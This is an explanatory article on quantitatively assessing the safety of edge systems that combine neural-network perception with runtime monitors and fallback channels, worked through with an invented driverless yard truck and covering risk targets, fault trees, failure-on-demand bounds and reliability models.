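# Assessing the overall safety of an edge system that combines learned components, monitors and safety architectures

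## The system, its safety measures and the case for them

An edge system is a device that runs a machine-learned component on its own limited hardware, close to its sensors and actuators, instead of sending the data to a distant server. The learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, describe a small example in which a network on an automotive microcontroller works out the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, so no physical position sensor is needed. Other edge systems recognise obstacles for a delivery robot, or people in front of a forklift.

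When a wrong output can injure someone, engineers usually protect the device in several ways at once. They make the learned component robust, so that it still works correctly when its inputs are disturbed. They add monitors, which check the component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. They also choose a safety architecture, which is the arrangement of the learned component, monitors, fallback channels and the logic that chooses between them. A fallback channel is a separate path that can bring the system to a safe state without the learned component. Each measure has its own test results, but a site owner or regulator cannot judge how safe the whole device is from any one of them alone.

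### An automated yard truck

An invented example is a driverless truck that moves trailers around a freight yard and must stop for people. A camera films the way ahead, and an embedded neural network detects people in the images. A monitor runs beside the detector and slows the truck when its checks indicate that the detector is unreliable, for instance because glare has washed out the picture. The truck also carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The fallback channel uses fixed rules, with no learning in them, to apply the brakes when the lidar registers something too close in front.

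The truck has an operational design domain, the conditions (surfaces, speeds, lighting and weather) under which its designers intend it to work. Its great advantage over a car is that standing still is nearly always safe. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) note in *The Safety Shell* that a simple fallback is much harder to accept on a motorway, where stopping in the fast lane is not a safe state.

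### Why one measure is rarely enough

Robustness is the obvious place to start, since a detector that never missed anyone would need no protection. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why nobody should expect such a detector. Training data has gaps, human annotators mislabel images, and training favours common cases over rare ones. Networks also pick up accidental regularities. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The report concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect". It also notes that on RobustBench, a standard benchmark of resistance to deliberately manipulated images, accuracy under attack is still not much above 70%. This is a harsh test that does not measure how often a yard truck would miss a pedestrian, but the result does show that training alone has not removed a known weakness.

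So engineers add a monitor. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the learned component was trained. They typically compare the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of familiar ones. But according to the National Academies, a network learns only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from the old kinds in some other feature, its representation can look ordinary, and the monitor may not raise an alarm. A monitor that checks for fog or darkness may depend on the same error-prone camera as the network. Engineers can test the monitor on unusual inputs that they have collected, but before deployment they cannot check whether those resemble the unusual inputs to come.

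Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers often don't need to show that the AI is safe, provided that a conventional safety function prevents it from causing harm. Their example for collision avoidance is lidar or radar with simple rules, which is similar to the truck's fallback channel. The AI's mistakes then cause unnecessary interventions, which are a reliability problem and need less rigorous assurance.

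This is good advice where the simple channel can ensure safety on its own. The truck's lidar rules respond to distance, and a rule that braked for every object within range would stop the truck at each trailer it came to collect. Designers will therefore narrow the zone in which the rules apply. The narrower they make it, the more the truck depends on the camera to detect people who approach from the side. The detector is then part of the safety function again, and someone has to produce evidence about it.

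### Three common architectures

In the doer/checker/fallback pattern, a complex "doer" proposes an action, a checker tests the proposal and a selector decides what reaches the actuators. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version for automated driving. The learned channel detects objects, predicts their movement and produces steering and speed commands. The checker evaluates the intermediate results and the final commands. The selector can approve the commands, reject them or hand over to a fallback channel that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk state. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this arrangement is attractive because it limits the parts of the system that need a high degree of trust.

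Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a checker that relies on the doer's picture of the surroundings can catch bad planning but not bad perception. If a person is missing from that picture, the checker will approve a path straight through them. Giving the checker separate sensing fixes this, but its false detections then trigger the fallback, and braking hard for an object that isn't there is itself a hazard.

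Simplex is an older, related architecture that control engineers introduced in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a safety monitor that switches between them. Engineers can verify the simple controller by conventional means because it is small.

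The switching rule is the hard part, because the monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. For an inverted pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to bring the pendulum back to balance, and used the edge of that set as the switching boundary. For a small rover with a camera and a lidar, they had no equations that captured every hazard, so they used a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles. In both trials, the safe controller coped with the learned component's unsafe behaviour. These two demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail.

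Both controllers ran on one chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, separated the neural network and its Linux system from the safety functions. This suits edge systems, which often have no room or power for a second computer. But because the parts still share hardware, a common-cause failure is possible, in which one fault or condition could defeat several safety measures at once.

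The third pattern is redundant channels. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a nominal and a fallback driving channel, each with its own sensors, driving-strategy computer, brakes and power steering. Only the nominal channel includes the drive unit. If the nominal channel fails, the fallback channel takes over driving.

Duplication of this kind works well against broken parts but much less well against limitations that both channels share, and such limitations matter more. Hanselaar and colleagues cite earlier work on supervised automated driving in which 14% of test disengagements came from faults and 69% from functional insufficiencies. These are built-in limitations that become dangerous in particular circumstances even though nothing has broken. Two copies of one detector will miss the same crouching worker. Channels of different design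 may disagree, but a disagreement does not show which of them is right, and a vehicle that stops at every disagreement will get little work done.

The yard truck combines these patterns. Its monitor is a checker with a mild response, because slowing the truck gives it more time but does not guarantee a stop. Its lidar channel has its own sensor and acts on measured distance, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. Measurements are needed to show how far the camera and lidar still fail together.

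### Demands, failures and what an assessor does not know

A demand is an occasion when the system must act to prevent harm. For the truck, a demand occurs when a person steps into its path. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails dangerously on a randomly chosen demand. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance but does not count as a dangerous failure.

The probability of failure on demand depends on what counts as a demand. Salako and Muhammad treat every run of a classifier as one demand, which makes sense when the classifier is being assessed but would be misleading for the truck. One person crossing the yard appears in many camera frames. The detector can miss several of them while the truck still brakes in time, or miss only the few that the truck needs to brake in time. A miss rate per frame is therefore not a probability of failure on demand. The probability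 is also defined for a "randomly chosen" demand, which presupposes a particular mix of demands, so the same truck can have a different probability of failure in another yard or on the night shift.

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures of the monitored part that a monitor or fallback channel catches in time. If the detector fails on a demand with probability p and a single protective measure has coverage c, the probability of an uncaught failure is p × (1 − c). Suppose a detector fails dangerously 100 times and a monitor averts the harm in 80 of those cases. Coverage is 80%, and 20 failures get through. Even an accurate alarm adds nothing to coverage if it comes too late for the brakes. A second measure with 80% coverage would not necessarily reduce the 20 to 4, because those 20 may be the hard cases for it as well.

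These probabilities describe chance in the world, which is different from an assessor's uncertainty about them. The truck has some probability of failure on demand in a given yard, as a bent coin has some probability of landing heads, but nobody knows exactly what it is. More testing narrows the assessor's uncertainty but does not make the truck safer. Salako and Muhammad treat the failure probability as an unknown quantity and ask how strongly the evidence supports the claim that it lies below some bound. Confidence is the degree of belief, or the statistical level, at which an assessor holds such a claim to be true. "At most one failure in 1,000 demands, with 95% confidence" therefore contains two different probabilities, a bound on the truck's probability of failure and the assessor's confidence in that bound.

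The distinction matters in practice. In another invented example, one assessor is certain that a truck fails on one demand in 1,000. A second gives a 90% chance that the truck never fails and a 10% chance that it fails on one demand in 100. Both should assign a probability of 0.001 to failure on the next demand. Over 1,000 demands, however, the first expects about one failure, while the second faces a 10% chance of having released a truck that fails about ten times.

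Machine-learning engineers make a similar distinction about a network's errors on its inputs. The National Academies call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from too little data and "aleatoric" when it comes from causes such as measurement noise or features of the scene that no sensor captures. A detector's score of 0.99 for "no person here" is not an assessor's confidence that the truck is safe.

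### The assurance case and the assurance model

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Vehicle engineers mostly call it a safety case, the term in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), which ties the claim to a particular application in a specified environment. The usual building blocks are claims, arguments and evidence. In a pedestrian example from UL Standards & Engagement, the aim of avoiding pedestrians breaks down into steering around those the vehicle has detected and stopping where it cannot steer around them. The yard truck only stops, so a small version of its case could look like this:

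| Element | Content for the yard truck |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | When a person steps into its path, the truck fails to prevent harm no more often than its safety target allows. |
| Argument | Harm requires that the detector fails and that neither the monitor's slowing nor the lidar channel averts the collision. The evidence limits how often all of this happens together. |
| Evidence | Staged crossings with dummies, recordings from the yard, braking tests, analysis of the lidar rules. |
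| Assumption | The staged crossings resemble the ones that occur in the yard. |

A critic might object that all the dummies wore bright clothing, while dark fabric reflects less laser light. This objection is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the case. The truck's makers have to answer it or weaken the claim.

Most of the difficulty in the argument row lies in the word "together", which requires combining separate pieces of evidence into one judgement of system safety. An assurance model is the explicit calculation or reasoning scheme that does this. A well-organised safety case can still lack one. For example, it can list the detector's accuracy, the monitor's alarm rate and the lidar's test certificate, then conclude that the truck is safe without explaining how the three results support that conclusion.

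The evidence needed depends on the architecture. For a system that relies on a monitor and a conventional backup, Winther and Fredriksen set out claims that its makers need to substantiate. The monitor must detect that the system has left its defined bounds and hand over to the backup before the state becomes unsafe. The backup must then be able to avoid the unsafe state. The AI and the monitor must not be able to make the backup fail. This last claim is easy to overlook in a truck whose channels share a computer, a power supply and one set of brakes.

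### What the standards require

Four standards dominate this work for vehicles. Judging by their published scopes and descriptions, none prescribes a method for calculating the combined safety of a learned component, its monitors and its fallback channels. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Developers must rate hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability, and the resulting integrity level determines how rigorous development must be. Scholz and colleagues note that the standard sets failure-rate limits for hardware but only development and verification methods for software. The 2018 second edition is current, and Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) reports that a third is in draft. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and asks developers to find the conditions that trigger them, improve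 the design and evaluate the remaining risk. It supplies a general argument framework, and ISO labels its annex on verification and validation informative, meaning that the annex gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the approach to AI elements and describes properties, such as robustness, that can support a safety claim. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 remain in force, though ISO has marked both for revision and opened a working-draft study for ISO 21448 in July 2026. UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. Its latest edition is the third, published as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk.

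These documents fit the yard truck only loosely. The three ISO documents address series-production road vehicles, and a truck confined to a private yard may not count as one. UL 4600 also covers autonomous products in mining and agriculture. The documents give the truck's makers a good list of what to examine, but the makers have to choose and defend the level of risk themselves, and then the calculation whose result they will compare with it.

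## Setting a safety target and dividing it among the parts

"Safe enough" can be tested only once someone turns it into a number, using a rule called a risk acceptance criterion. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out that ISO 21448 lists several such criteria and permits others. The choice matters because the same truck can pass one respectable criterion and fail another.

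### Criteria for acceptable risk

The principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British law. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower limit requires no further action. Between the limits, the makers must reduce the risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes the two limits from risk consultants. The upper limit is about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, close to the risk of dying on the road. The lower limit is about 1 in 10 million, close to the chance of a lightning strike.

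Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten. The railway standard EN 50126 allows a technical system to add at most one twentieth of that rate, since people live with the risks of several systems at once. Using recent mortality figures, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 deaths per million people per year.

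Positive risk balance requires the new system to be safer than what it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this view when it made licensing conditional on automated systems causing less harm than human drivers. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as their baseline, though only the EU text ties the comparison to the system's operational design domain. A related French railway principle, GAMAB ("generally at least as good as"), compares the new system with an existing technical system, so it is little help if no similar system exists.

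The makers of the yard truck choose positive risk balance. In this invented example, human drivers strike one person per 100 truck-years, where a truck-year is one truck working for one year. The target is half that rate, or 0.005 people struck per truck-year.

To compare this with the other criteria, suppose that 20 people work in the yard, all equally exposed to one truck, and that one strike in ten is fatal. These figures are also invented. At its target, the truck would cause 0.005 × 0.1 ÷ 20 deaths per worker per year, which is 25 per million.

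| Benchmark | Deaths per million people per year | The truck at 25 per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-driven truck | 50 | Halves the risk |
| ALARP, upper limit | 100 | Below the limit |
| ALARP, lower limit | 0.1 | Above it, so the makers must look for further reductions |
| MEM | 2.5 | Exceeds it tenfold |

The truck is half as dangerous as the human-driven trucks it replaces, but it still fails MEM by a wide margin. The results differ because positive risk balance tests whether the replacement is an improvement, while MEM tests whether the machine's own risk is small, whatever was there before. Positive risk balance seems the fairer test for workers who already share the yard with human-driven trucks, but it cannot be applied to a new yard with no trucks to replace. The truck also slightly exceeds the accepted risk of death at work, which Junietz and colleagues put at around 10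 per million per year.

### Why ALARP and a number belong together

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, build on a structure they proposed in 2021. That structure splits the assurance case near the top into two claims: that the risk from the learned component is as low as reasonably practicable, and that the component meets a numerical target.

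Each claim rules out systems that would satisfy the other. A team can do everything reasonable to improve a detector and still end up with one that misses too many people, because the technology isn't good enough yet. Only a fixed limit excludes that detector. Conversely, a team can meet a lax target with careless work. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning function for a small risk that people have always accepted without any warning. Even an unreliable warning is an improvement, so it could meet the target, but ALARP still obliges the makers to remove the faults they reasonably can.

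The two claims also require different work. Better training and analysis reduce the risk and so support the ALARP claim, but they do not show that the component has met its numerical target. Showing this requires separate testing on data the developers have not used to build the component.

### The baseline is an estimate too

A target of half the human rate depends on how the human rate is measured. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality figure and recommends comparable loss rates from the intended operating domain, counting injuries as well as deaths. It also considers whether the new system moves risk onto vulnerable people. A truck that had fewer collisions with other vehicles but struck more pedestrians could have a lower total loss rate, but pedestrians would have good reason to object to it.

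There is often very little data for setting a safety target. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) wanted to base the target for an underwater inspection robot on the performance of human divers and remote operators. They warn that a lack of statistics on that performance could prevent this, and they urge the industry to start collecting them.

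If the human rate for the truck came from a single strike in 100 truck-years of records, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about one strike per 4,000 truck-years to one per 18. Halving the estimate does not cover that much uncertainty. The worked example in ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, allows for such uncertainty by taking the least favourable end of the traffic statistics and then applying a safety factor. The truck's makers would do better to pool records from many yards, if the yards are alike.

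### Why deterministic software can have a failure probability

Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically. A trained network in the same internal state gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so it is either always right or always wrong about that image, whereas a brake valve wears out and fails at an unpredictable moment.

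The randomness comes from the situations that arise in the yard. Suppose the detector always misses a person who crouches in front of a low sun, and never misses anyone else. If one demand in 10,000 involves such a person, the detector's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 10,000. If the truck moves to a yard whose main lane faces west, the probability could rise to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the software.

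Dong and colleagues put this formally for classifiers. Their operational profile, Op(x), gives the probability that x is the next input. The probability of misclassification on a random input is then:

P(misclassification) = sum of Op(x) over every input x that the classifier gets wrong

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. The formula depends on which inputs the software gets wrong and how often those inputs occur, so an assessor needs evidence about both. Kläs and colleagues think the approach particularly suits learned components, because they are likely to retain some faults and engineers have good techniques for estimating how often operation will trigger those faults.

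### From truck-years to demands

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets a failure rate per hour for functions that work continuously and a failure probability for functions that act on demand. Kläs and colleagues give collision avoidance as an example of a continuous function and a manual safety shutdown as an example of an on-demand one. The truck's detector could be classed as either, because it runs all the time but its failure to detect people can cause harm only when someone is present.

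A formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448 connects the two kinds of target:

rate of dangerous failures = probability of failure on a demand × rate of demands

In the invented yard, people step into the truck's path 50 times a year. The target of 0.005 strikes per truck-year therefore allows 0.005 ÷ 50 = 0.0001 failures per demand, or 1 in 10,000. To get an hourly target, the makers would divide 0.005 by the truck's working hours in a year.

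This calculation counts every failure as hitting a person. Some people would get out of the way, but the makers would need evidence of how many before relaxing the target.

A target set per demand suits tests that stage demands, but the yearly risk also depends on how many demands occur. Aviation has the same difficulty because its accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so analysts count them per flight. Junietz and colleagues cite about one fatal accident per ten million flights and note that a person who flies 20 times a year runs ten times the annual risk of one who flies twice. Similarly, a truck that only just met a target of one strike per 10,000 demands would, in a yard with 500 demands a year, strike someone every 20 years on average, which is five times the human rate assumed here. Human drivers would presumably do worse in the busier yard too, so its owner needs a new human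 baseline as well as a new count of demands.

The count may also change once the truck arrives. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work that an automated system can influence the situations it operates in. Workers who learn that the truck always stops may start walking in front of it.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

The target of 1 in 10,000 applies to the whole truck, but the team training the detector needs its own figure. The team can derive one using a fault tree, which starts from the harmful event and works down through logic gates to the failures of individual parts. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above it, and the probabilities of rare failures roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, and their probabilities multiply, provided that each is calculated given the failures already assumed.

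Dong and colleagues begin building such a tree with a hazard and operability study. A team of experts uses guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to identify how the data flows between components could deviate, then works out the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. For the underwater robot, a misclassification could send a wrong value from object detection to obstacle avoidance and end in a collision with a pipeline. The team then writes out each chain of events from cause to consequence, which becomes one path through the fault tree. In this example, the misclassification is at the bottom of the path and the loss of a safe distance is at the top.

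Engineers can calculate upwards through the finished tree from known failure probabilities, or start from the tolerable probability at the top and look for a practical way to divide it among the parts. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to repeat this several times, retraining the learned component whenever it cannot stay within its share.

For the truck, harm occurs if shared parts such as the brakes fail, or if the detector fails and neither the monitor nor the lidar channel averts the collision:

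P(harm on a demand) ≈ P(shared parts fail) + P(detector fails) × (1 − C)

Here C is the combined coverage of the monitor and the lidar channel. The makers might start by reserving 2 in 100,000 for the shared parts, which leaves 8 in 100,000 for everything else (these figures are also invented). C then has to be at least 99.2% if they expect the detector to fail on 1 demand in 100, and at least 99.6% if they expect it to fail on 1 in 50.

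The fault tree does not show which division of the target is best. The National Academies describe the accuracy target of a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. A division can appear to meet the overall target only because it assumes that the parts fail independently. A monitor with 92% coverage and a lidar channel with 90% have a combined coverage of 99.2% if their misses are independent, but less if the same cases are hard for both. Betschinske and colleagues accept separate targets for redundant channels only where an analysis has ruled out shared failure modes or the statistical model allows for them.

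The component's target must also specify which errors count. In Kläs and colleagues' example of a stop-sign detector in a car, an error counts only if the detector misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. Their illustrative target is a probability of such an error below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

An average can still hide a high failure rate in one part of the operating domain. Suppose that 1% of demands occur at dusk, and that the truck fails on 1 in 100 of those and on no others. It meets the overall target exactly, but people who work at dusk face a hundred times the average risk on each demand. The National Academies recommend setting lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm, and verifying performance across the whole domain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a matching calculation,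 which multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario and adds the results. Reporting the separate terms alongside the total shows which scenarios contribute most to the risk.

### Frames are not demands

The easiest mistake to make is comparing the target with the detector's accuracy per image. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found both kinds of figure in an earlier safety-case template, which did not connect them. One sample claim limited crashes per million miles, and another put a detector's accuracy at 87% on images of traffic lights.

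They fill the gap with "hazardous misperception patterns", which are sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash. Engineers identify these sequences for each dangerous scenario, then work out how often the component produces them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the approach to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses an object only after nine consecutive missed frames. Five more lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14 missed frames.

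How often such runs occur depends on whether misses cluster. Two detectors can each miss a person in 1% of frames but fail at very different rates. The first detector's misses are independent, so the chance that any particular 14 frames are all misses is 0.01 to the power of 14, effectively zero. The second misses 1 person in 100 in every frame they appear in, perhaps because of dark clothing against a dark wall. Under the same 14-frame rule, it would fail on 1 demand in 100, which is a hundred times the target for the whole truck.

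Real detectors fall somewhere between, but assuming that errors are independent across frames is unsafe because successive frames show nearly the same scene. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied the car's perception errors. Detecting the vehicle in more frames helped only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection.

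Some requirements already address sequences of images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss each pedestrian in at most one image. This improves on a requirement for per-image accuracy, but it places no limit on the remaining 1% of sequences, where a persistent failure would occur.

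Two targets can have the same value but count different failures. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that severe perception misses must be rarer than 1 in 10,000 for a car on a highway to match human drivers. The yard truck's target is also 1 in 10,000, but it counts failures of the whole truck per demand, so neither figure can be used as evidence for the other.

### False alarms need their own limit

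The probability of failure on demand doesn't count unnecessary stops, so a truck that braked every few metres could still get a perfect score. The emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 treats unintended braking as a separate hazard because a vehicle close behind may hit the braking vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the example limits unintended braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Unintended braking happens when there is no demand, so its limit has to be a rate per hour or per distance.

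That limit is strict, because most false stops hurt nobody. Engineers can instead divide the acceptable rate of injury by the chance that a false stop causes an injury. Suppose a vehicle follows closely during one hard stop in ten, its driver fails to react in one of ten such cases, and half of the resulting collisions cause injury. One false stop in 200 then injures someone, so the truck's acceptable rate of false stops is 200 times its acceptable rate of injury.

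The safety assessment should count injuries from false stops together with those from strikes. If false stops injured 0.005 people per truck-year, they would cancel the whole improvement over human drivers, even if the truck met its target of 1 in 10,000 on every kind of demand.

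## Estimating how often the learned component fails

The yard truck's fault tree needs a figure for how often the detector fails on a demand. The most direct way to get one is to run the detector through many encounters with people and count the misses. An encounter counts as a miss if the detector registers the person too late for the truck to stop, however many frames it gets right afterwards.

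In the invented example, the detector misses 40 people in 20,000 independent encounters. Its estimated probability of failure on demand is 40 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0020, or 1 in 500. Another 20,000 encounters might by chance have given 33 misses or 48, so the makers also need an upper bound on the failure probability that accounts for this variation.

### The binomial upper bound

If every encounter has the same probability p of a miss, and the encounters are independent, the number of misses in n encounters follows the binomial distribution. To find the 95% upper bound on p, engineers raise p until the chance of seeing 40 or fewer misses in 20,000 encounters drops to 5%. This happens when p is about 0.0026, at which they would expect 52 misses.

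The calculation is simpler when there are no failures. If a system fails on each demand with probability p, the probability that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

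To demonstrate the whole truck's target of 1 in 10,000 this way, the makers would need 30,000 demands without a failure. One failure would raise the number to about 47,000. At 50 demands a year, one truck would take 600 years to meet 30,000, so makers stage encounters or pool recordings from many yards.

The monitor and the lidar channel help the detector meet that target by catching some of its failures. The trial division of the target left 8 in 100,000 for detector failures that both miss. Together they must catch 96% of the detector's failures if it fails with probability 0.0020, and 96.9% if it fails with probability 0.0026.

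The bound accounts only for random variation in the sample. The true failure rate could be higher than the bound if annotators overlooked some of the people in the recordings, or if the test encounters were easier than those in the yard.

### When the tests are correlated

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, so successive camera frames, which are nearly identical, cannot count as separate tests. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which each object first becomes visible, but this discards the later frames, on which the truck's braking may depend.

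Encounters can resemble one another too. Suppose the makers staged the 20,000 encounters in 2,000 sessions of ten crossings, each session with one dummy in one kind of light. In the extreme case, the detector either detects the dummy in all ten crossings of a session or misses it in all ten. The 40 misses then come from 4 of the 2,000 sessions. The estimated miss rate is still 0.0020, but the makers have only 2,000 independent results, so the 95% bound rises from 0.0026 to about 0.0046. The monitor and lidar channel would then need a combined coverage of 98.3%.

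Software failures often cluster in this way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons, drawn from earlier work. Inputs that cause a program to fail tend to lie close together, and a system that enters a region of such inputs may stay there for a while. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Operating conditions can also become steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

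Salako and Zhao's model uses two probabilities, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a test fails when the previous one has failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. An assessor knows neither value and usually has only a few loose beliefs about them, such as being 75% sure that x is at most 1 in 100,000. Many probability distributions fit such beliefs, so Salako and Zhao search for the one that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the test results.

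Slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure probability. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, and does not believe that the software could be free of faults, the bound becomes 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

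Passing more tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system. If test results are perfectly correlated, the first result determines all the others, so a poor system that fails with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests in a row. A much better system, with independent failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A million straight passes are therefore evidence for the poor system over the better one. In practice, such a record might mean that every test was easy or that the test equipment did not detect failures.

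These figures are worst cases over everything the assessor has not ruled out. A bound of 0.1 therefore means that the much lower bound rested almost entirely on the assumption of independence, not that the system is likely to fail one time in ten. A few failures among many successes rule out this worst case, since perfect correlation would have produced only failures or only successes. The truck's 40 misses are useful here. The makers can check whether the misses bunch together by day, place or clothing, and they can spread further encounters over more varied conditions. If the misses do bunch, Salako and Zhao find that reaching the same confidence takes considerably more testing.

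### The Reliability Assessment Model

Even 20,000 varied encounters cover a tiny share of the images that a camera could produce. A detector that recognises a person in one recording might fail on almost the same image with slightly more noise. Dong and colleagues developed their Reliability Assessment Model (RAM) to bring such near neighbours into the estimate. The model is for classifiers, and it has four steps:

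1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. To choose the size, the assessor measures how close differently labelled examples come to each other in the data, and keeps the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate how often operation visits each cell. A technique called kernel density estimation does this by spreading each collected data point over its surroundings, which turns separate points into a smooth map of probability.
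3. Estimate the chance of a misclassification within each cell, for example by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the errors. Labelled data in the cell supplies the correct answer. If the cell holds no data, the assessor uses the label that the classifier itself gives most often there. If it holds data with conflicting labels, the assessor sets the failure chance to 1.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add the results.

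In symbols, with m cells:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability of misclassifying the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of misclassifying an input in that cell. This λ is unrelated to the one in the model of correlated tests. If 1 input in 100 falls in a cell and the classifier gets 2% of those inputs wrong, the cell contributes 0.0002 to λ.

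Both figures for each cell are estimates, so each has a variance. Dong and colleagues combine these into a variance for λ, treating all the estimates as independent. They add 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate of λ to get a 97.5% upper bound.

The worked example is a challenge that Siemens Mobility set, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes. The square was divided into 250 × 250 cells. A plain average over the cells, which ignores how often each one comes up in use, gave a failure probability of 0.0030. Weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.0049, because the points were densest near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

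For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so there are too many to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (8 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 16 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). They estimated the density of use in this compressed space. They then turned points back into images, sampled small pixel changes around each image and took a weighted average of the failure rates. For each dataset, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors.

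| Classifier | Error on the ordinary test set | RAM estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points in a square | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The CIFAR-10 results show why the extra work can be worthwhile. The classifier with ordinary training has the lower test error but a much worse RAM estimate, because small changes to its input images often cause errors.

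In the other rows, the RAM estimate for the ordinary MNIST classifier is about a fiftieth of its test error, and the estimate for the points in a square is less than a third of the test error. If the test data represents the inputs seen in operation, as Dong and colleagues assume, the test error directly estimates the same probability. An assessor should not use the lower figure without explaining the gap.

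Labelling empty cells by the classifier's own vote is one possible cause, since a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong then counts as one where it is always right. In the image experiments, the compression may also remove the odd features that make some digits hard to read.

The upper bound for the points in a square, also 0.0049, looks too low as well. With the variance that Dong and colleagues report, 0.000004, their formula gives about 0.0088, unless the reported figure is a standard deviation. A bound of 0.0088 would still be only half the test error.

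The method looks sounder when the model has few inputs. Dong and colleagues also applied it to CORONET, a hospital decision-support model with 11 inputs, and got about the same failure probability as they did from 100,000 plain random samples.

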